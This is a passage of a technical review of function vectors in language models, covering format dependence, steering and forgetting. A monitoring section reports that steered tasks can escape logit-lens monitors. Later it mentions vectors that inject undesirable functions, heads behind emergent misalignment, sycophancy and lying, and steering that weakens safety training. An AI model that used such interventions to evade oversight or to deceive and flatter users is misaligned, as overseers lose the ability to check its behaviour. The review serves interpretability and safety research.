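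Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they hold different information. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention. The team also took the heads found with one kind of prompt and used their activations from the other. Accuracy fell either way, but usually by less when they used demonstration activations from the instruction heads. Those heads apparently play a minor part in learning from examples, while the demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

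Davidson and colleagues conclude that prompting with instructions and prompting with demonstrations engage different, partly overlapping mechanisms, but they say they cannot rule out a common representation that their method missed. In the heads common to both sets, the activations for instructions and demonstrations were more alike in later layers, which is a sign of convergence. Two different signals could still trigger the same computation later in the model.

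### Multiple choice and the "salty" example

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) changed the format while keeping the examples the same. They used seven concepts, including antonyms and cause and effect, in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice, where the answer is a letter in brackets. The four models came from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and had up to 72 billion parameters.

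They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal). In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had a mean similarity of 0.90, whatever the concept. Vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. The vectors still differed by question type when the multiple-choice answers were words instead of letters.

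The team then looked for heads that represent a concept the same way in every format. For each head, they computed the similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They scored the head by correlating these similarities with a table that has a 1 where two prompts share a concept and a 0 where they don't. They summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to get a concept vector (CV). These heads are in similar layers to the FV heads, but the top five of each kind did not overlap in any model, and the top 20 of each kind shared zero to four heads.

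Opiełka's team compared the vectors' effects on prompts that mix antonym examples with English-to-French translations. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B assigned a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The table shows, in percentage points, which tokens gained the most probability when the team added an antonym vector.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
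|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin French antonyms, so the French function vector encoded the antonym relation together with the language. The multiple-choice function vector mainly made the model start a multiple-choice answer. Concept vectors gave smaller gains overall when the formats matched, but transferred better when the formats differed. In Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English examples promoted the Spanish antonym, not the English one. They had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts, so they can strengthen a task already in the prompt but, unlike function vectors, cannot start one.

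Opiełka and colleagues read a function vector as encoding something like "antonym in MC format" (MC for multiple choice). The steering results support this, but the near-orthogonality alone would not rule out a shared antonym component. Suppose a vector is the sum of a format part $f$ and a concept part $c$, with all the different parts at right angles and $f$ three times as long as $c$. Two concepts in one format then have a similarity of

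$$\frac{|f|^2}{|f|^2 + |c|^2} = \frac{9}{10}$$

and one concept in two formats has a similarity of 1/10. This would look much like the measured pattern, even though the concept part is identical in both formats.

Another of the team's experiments favours function vectors, showing that FV heads carry task information that works across formats. The team took head outputs from prompts in one format and patched them into corrupted prompts in another. In Llama 3.1 70B, this again picked out FV heads and none of the top five concept heads. Patching the best head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones raised the right answer's probability by 0.23, and patching from French into English raised it by 0.41. From open-ended English into multiple choice, however, the best head added only 0.02.

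### Changing only the wording

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found that function vectors carry over well between differently worded prompts. He tested 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with eight templates per task. Applying each template's vector to the other seven gives 56 ordered pairs per task in each model, or 4,032 in all.

In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the antonym vectors scored 73.8% on their own template and 74.4% on others. English-to-Spanish translation had the largest drop, from 83.3% to 65.6%. Moving vectors between templates of different styles, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =", lowered scores no more than moving them between templates of the same style.

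This is less of a challenge to Opiełka's result than it looks. Nadaf did not select heads. His vector is the difference between two averages of the whole residual stream at a layer:

$$v = \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{five examples}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{no examples}}\big]$$

Both averages come from the same template, so the subtraction removes much of what the template contributes. Todd's and Opiełka's sums keep that contribution. Nadaf also reports the best result over many layers and strengths.

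His templates also all name the task, so the model did not need the vector to identify it. The vector worked best on tasks the model could already partly do without it. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 8% on capitals without the vector, even with direct questions such as "What is the capital of {X}?" Some of the gain on capitals probably comes from getting the model to answer directly.

### Where the results conflict

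Most of these experiments varied different things. Todd's team varied labels and surrounding text, Nadaf varied wording, Davidson's team replaced examples with instructions, and Opiełka's team varied the answer format and the language. A vector can work across different wordings and still be tied to one kind of answer. The most informative missing experiment would use Opiełka's prompts, subtract each format's average vector from the function vectors for that format, and test whether the remainders for the same concept are similar across formats.

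The evidence on language comes closer to a real disagreement. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for translating English into a single language on ten target languages. Correct translations rose in the model's ranking of next tokens in all ten. In three small models, translation into different languages shared 6 to 8 of the top 10 heads. Part of the vector therefore seems to encode translation in general. But a word can rise thousands of places and still be far from the top. And in the experiment by Feucht and colleagues described earlier, moving FV heads' outputs changed the language of the answer. Both results would follow if the vector contained a general translation signal and a weaker or stronger preference for one language.

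Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, found that vectors for labelling the emotions in a text transfer almost completely between languages. On English texts, Qwen3-8B's macro-F1 (a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false labels) was 36.4 without a vector, 53.7 with one from English examples and 54.4 with one from Spanish examples. The possible answers are the same six emotions whatever the language of the text, whereas Opiełka's French prompts required French answers. The findings may therefore differ because of the language of the output rather than the input.

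Vectors other than function vectors may represent conditions more abstractly. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) describes heads that encode the condition for choosing items from a list. The encoded condition still had its effect when the researchers moved it to prompts with another layout or in another language, which shows that a representation can be both causal and fairly independent of format.

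### Monitoring which task a model is doing

If a function vector always encoded a task in the same way, a monitor could detect it and show what the model was about to do. Davidson and colleagues write that the vector's dependence on how a task is presented "portends a challenge" for this kind of oversight in realistic settings, including prompts that disguise a task. A monitor built from demonstrations could miss the same task given as an instruction. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors tend to appear only at the colon just before an answer, so a monitor would also find little if it read other tokens.

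Nadaf asks whether a monitor would notice that someone had steered the model. He used the logit lens to check whether the right answer was among the ten likeliest tokens at any layer of an unsteered run. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the answer did not show up in the lens. On the capitals task in the base Llama 3.1 8B, steering accuracy reached 88%, while lens accuracy never exceeded 5.6%. A small neural network trained to read the activations recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. Lens accuracy on the capitals task peaked at only 7.8% even after steering, but in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering made some previously hidden answers readable.

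Nadaf found function vectors with over 90% accuracy that decoded to incoherent tokens. These included vectors for the past tense, whereas Todd's past-tense vectors decoded to sensible verbs. Nadaf therefore warns that monitors that decode activations into words may miss interventions that use such vectors, and that only behavioural tests can show whether a vector works.

The warning is reasonable, but the size of the gap is doubtful. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a short output, up to five tokens for most tasks, while the lens checked only the next token. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token probabilities, so if the steered model had been about to output "Paris", the lens should have shown it there. Many of the correct answers therefore probably came a token or more later. A fairer test would apply the lens at the token where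 the answer appears.

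## Function vectors as a tool for steering and editing models

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector $v$ to its internal activations while it runs:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \lambda v$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength. The weights don't change, so the effect lasts only while the vector is being added. Function vectors fit this formula with $\lambda = 1$, but most steering vectors are computed differently. Contrastive activation addition, a widely used method, takes the difference between the model's average activations on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that don't. In-context vectors (ICVs), a method from Liu and colleagues, also come from contrasting examples, and the user adds them at every layer. Both methods use whole activations, whereas a function vector is built only from the outputs of attention heads selected by a causal test and is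 added at a single layer.

Weight editing makes a lasting change instead. ROME, published by Meng, Bau and colleagues in 2022, locates the weights that store a fact and rewrites them so that the model gives a different answer.

### Why function vectors are attractive

Function vectors need no training and fairly little compute. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, report that extracting one took about 40 minutes of computing for a smaller model and four hours for a larger one. Adding it to a prompt then takes almost no extra compute. The mean-field method from Adler and colleagues needs even less computing, since it can work from a single prompt that shows the behaviour and doesn't need shuffled prompts. A function vector also comes from known attention heads, so when it fails, a researcher can examine those heads to look for the reason.

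It is less clear how much the search for heads adds. Nadaf made vectors without it, by subtracting average activations, and they still raised accuracy by an average of 25 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. Average accuracy on a task almost never fell below the unsteered score. Todd and colleagues had found a plain average of the whole stream much weaker than a function vector, but unlike Nadaf, they did not subtract a baseline or search over strengths.

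Todd and colleagues hope their work will make models easier to audit and control, but they also warn that bad actors could misuse it by "injecting or amplifying functions that cause undesirable behavior".

### Precise tasks and broad behaviour

Todd's and Liu's teams had tested their methods on very different tasks, so their results gave little evidence of which worked better. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) compared the two directly in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. Four tasks had precise answers: giving antonyms, giving synonyms, capitalising a word and naming a country's capital. Two were behavioural: rewriting a toxic sentence without the toxicity, and continuing a negative sentence in a positive tone.

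Function vectors beat ICVs on all four precise tasks, in every setting. Both were less accurate in ordinary sentences, but function vectors still improved considerably on the unsteered model, while ICVs did little or nothing for some tasks. ICVs did better on both behavioural tasks, and on sentiment transfer the function vector made positive continuations rarer than they were without steering. However, two ICVs made from different examples could have very different effects, even with the same number of examples and the same strength.

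The team also checked whether steering made the text repetitive. The best vectors of both kinds did little damage, but ICVs ruined the text when the strength was too high, and the highest safe strength varied widely between tasks.

To explain the split, Brumley's team added up the causal indirect effects (CIEs) of the 20 most influential heads for each task. Function vectors worked well where the total was high, as for capitals, and poorly where it was low, as for detoxification. The team concludes that no small set of heads carries the broader behaviours, so summing the outputs of a few heads cannot capture them. This is plausible, but a low CIE could also come from the measure itself, because it records the rise in the probability of one right answer, and a toxic sentence can be rewritten well in many ways.

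Adding the function vector at the middle layer instead of a third of the way up improved average behavioural performance by 10.36%, and adding it at two middle layers improved it by up to 21.36%. The same changes lowered accuracy on the precise tasks, and with more than two layers the text began to lose coherence. The function vectors therefore held some information about the behaviours, but the standard procedure did not use it well.

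The comparison was also uneven. Brumley and colleagues tuned the strength of the ICVs and the number of examples used to make them, but left function vectors at their standard strength, saying that function vectors have no such setting. Function vectors still did better on the precise tasks, but the lack of tuning may partly explain why they failed on the behavioural ones.

### Thirty-six models

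Da Silva and colleagues tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For function vectors, they used simple word tasks such as antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. They tried every layer, eight steering strengths from 0.5 to 64, and vectors built from 2 to 1,024 attention heads. They also tested Hendel's task vectors.

The table gives the share of model-task combinations in which steering without examples reached a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five examples.

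| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, fewer than half of the combinations reached even 50%, which is more damaging than the worse-looking figures in the 90% column. Todd's original vectors did not reach 90% on average either, and in GPT-J they recovered little more than half of the model's ability. The full search does much better, but it reports the best setting on the same 50 word pairs used for scoring, so it shows what is possible under favourable conditions. A user would have to find good settings for each model and task.

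Results followed no clear pattern by model family. OLMo 2 did fairly well, while Gemma 2 varied and its 27-billion-parameter version did especially badly. On average, function vectors worked better and task vectors worse in models with further training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning. Translation out of English was hard in many models. The team compared the models' depth, number of attention heads, vocabulary size and other design features, but none explained the differences.

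Da Silva and colleagues argue that the method rests on assumptions that often fail. One is that a few heads carry the information about the task. This holds for GPT-J, where a vector from 2 of its 448 heads nearly reached the best score on the capitals task. In the 7-billion-parameter Mistral v0.3, the capitals vector did nothing useful until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. A vector built from that many heads no longer identifies a few components, which is one of the method's main attractions. Another assumption is that every model responds to the vector at some layer. Some models did not respond at any layer, and in the others the best layer varied widely.

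Nadaf cites this work and found similar variation with his own vectors. The best steering on naming a word's category reached 90.2% in the base Gemma 2 9B and 8.5% in the base Llama 3.1 8B. Because his vectors worked best on tasks the model could already partly do, he concludes that they redirect existing abilities.

Other steering vectors are unreliable too. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested contrastive vectors on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions and the vector cleanly separated the two kinds of example. He suggests that a single direction is too simple to represent many behaviours. A user could measure both properties before steering to predict whether a vector will probably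 fail, but his evidence does not cover function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of selected attention heads.

### What steering changes inside the model

A steered model can give the right answer without being in the state it would reach by doing the task normally. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, looked for this difference. To have a task in which they could recognise a genuine change of state, they first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one, including a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They then found a small part of the activation, which they call a register, that stores this bit, and flipped the bit. The model applied the next move to the altered state 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another.

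Next they tried function vectors under the first set of rules. Vectors from demonstration prompts transferred poorly, so the team instead averaged head outputs over the model's own written states. Adding eight times the resulting vector produced the intended next state in 64.3% of cases. At most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay within the register. The two interventions had similar results but changed the activation in largely different ways. Later layers might still convert one change into the other.

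The team then tested ordinary word tasks, choosing one setting per model in which steering worked well. They started from prompts with shuffled labels and measured how far each intervention moved the model towards the right answer. A score of 1 in the table is the effect of restoring the last token's activation at every remaining layer to its normal value, taken from a prompt with correct examples.

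| Intervention | Qwen2.5 7B, past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Normal activation restored at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at the chosen strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector shrunk to the size of the normal change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's function vector, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

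The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the normal change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Only the past-tense vector worked in Llama, but a vector for the wrong task worked at least as well in Qwen, so success in Qwen is poor evidence that the vector encodes the past tense.

Shih and colleagues conclude that successful steering need not recreate the model's natural activation at that layer. The result is sound but narrow. Part of the vectors' extra length comes from the team's multipliers, 15 for Qwen and 10 for Llama. The reported lengths appear to include these, and if they do, the unmultiplied vectors were only about 5 and 2.6 times as long as the normal change. The layer also matters, because the team intervened at layers 7 and 8, but the heads that supplied the vectors are all at layer 13 or later. In a normal run those heads have not yet acted by layer 8, so copying the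 activation from there could not transfer their contribution. Hendel's team chose the layer for its accuracy and had far more success copying a whole state.

In another experiment, the team added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later layer, on four word tasks in both models. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until around layer 22 in Qwen or 18 in Llama to subtract it. These models seem to need the vector for much longer than a brief starting signal would last. Todd's team describes the vector as triggering a procedure, which might suggest such a signal.

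Differences between steering methods may matter less once the vector is added to the model. *What Drives Representation Steering?*, a 2026 case study of refusal steering, finds that vectors from different methods act through circuits that overlap by about 90% or more.

### Using function vectors to prevent forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on new tasks often damages its older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use function vectors to measure this damage. They also use the vectors to help control changes in the model's weights in order to limit the damage.

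The team fine-tuned four chat models on one task after another. After each stage, they extracted function vectors for general tests, such as common-sense questions, and compared them with the original vectors. Performance on a test usually fell as its vector turned away from its original direction, and recovered as the vector turned back. In one example, the similarity between the new and original vectors accounted for 87% of the variation in the test score.

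Two interventions suggest that the link is causal. Adding the original function vector back to a fine-tuned model restored some of the lost performance, with an average gain of 7.3 points in one experiment on Hellaswag, a sentence-completion test. Jiang and colleagues tried five layers for this intervention and reported the best, which probably overstates the gain. Subtracting the vector of the newly learned task also helped, in one case raising the Hellaswag score from 39.5 to 49.1. The researchers infer that fine-tuning mostly leaves the old abilities intact but makes the model activate the wrong one.

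Their training method adds two penalties to the usual loss:

$$\ell = \ell_{LM} + \alpha_1\,\ell_{FV} + \alpha_2\,\ell_{KL}$$

Here $\ell_{LM}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the weight of each penalty. The first penalty keeps the outputs of the ten function vector heads, the set $\mathcal{S}$, close to what they were before training on the current task:

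$$\ell_{FV} = \sum_{(l,k)\in\mathcal{S}} d\big(h^{\text{old}}_{lk}(x),\, h^{\text{new}}_{lk}(x)\big)$$

In this formula $h_{lk}(x)$ is the output of head $k$ in layer $l$ at the last token of input $x$, and $d$ is the ordinary straight-line distance. The second penalty compares predictions:

$$\ell_{KL} = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,P_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x)\;\big\|\;P_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x,\; h_9 + v)\,\big]$$

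KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The vector $v$ is the new task's function vector. It is taken from the original model and added at layer 9 of the model as it was before this round of training. The penalty therefore pushes the model being trained to do the task as the earlier model would with $v$ added, using a function it already has.

The gains are largest for in-context learning. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 54.4 on general tests with five examples in the prompt before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a series of classification tasks, its average fell to 27.7 with a standard method that trains small additions to the weights, but only to 53.2 when the two penalties were added. Averaged over four existing training methods and four task sequences, the penalties raised this model's scores by 17.5 points on prompts with examples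 and 5.4 points on prompts without them.

The penalties sometimes hurt performance. Combined with elastic weight consolidation, an older method that protects important weights, they lowered Llama 2's score on one sequence of newly learned tasks from 54.2 to 45.5. In Mistral, general performance without examples fell by 2.4 points after a mixed sequence. But in most combinations the penalties protected old abilities with little harm to new ones, and this is the most convincing practical use of function vectors so far. It is less certain that the choice of heads is the reason. Holding any ten heads steady might keep a model closer to its earlier behavior, and a run with ten random heads would show how much of the benefit comes from that.

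### Safety-relevant behaviour and larger models

Few people seem to have used function vectors on behaviour that matters for safety. One exception is detoxification in Brumley's comparison, where function vectors did poorly. The closest work from 2026 studies attention heads without building function vectors from them.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) concerns models that misbehave widely after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice. The researchers selected five heads in each of three fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Restoring those heads' contributions from the original model reduced the misbehaviour more than matched random replacements did. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and lying depend on a shared set of heads, in models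 with up to 32 billion parameters. In one analysis, though, a few of the shared heads pushed in opposite directions for the two behaviours in three of the six models.

These findings complicate Brumley and colleagues' explanation of their behavioural results, because a small set of heads can evidently influence a broad behaviour. The misalignment researchers found such heads by contrasting aligned and misaligned responses. This method does not require a single right answer, and it might produce better function vectors for behaviour.

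Steering can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the vector has another purpose. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) presents a way to find and remove the harmful part of a steering vector while keeping most of the intended effect. Nobody appears to have measured this side effect for function vectors.

Tests on very large models are missing as well. Todd's team and Da Silva's both tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, and Opiełka's tested up to 72 billion. Extracting and adding a function vector requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't try the method on the leading closed models.
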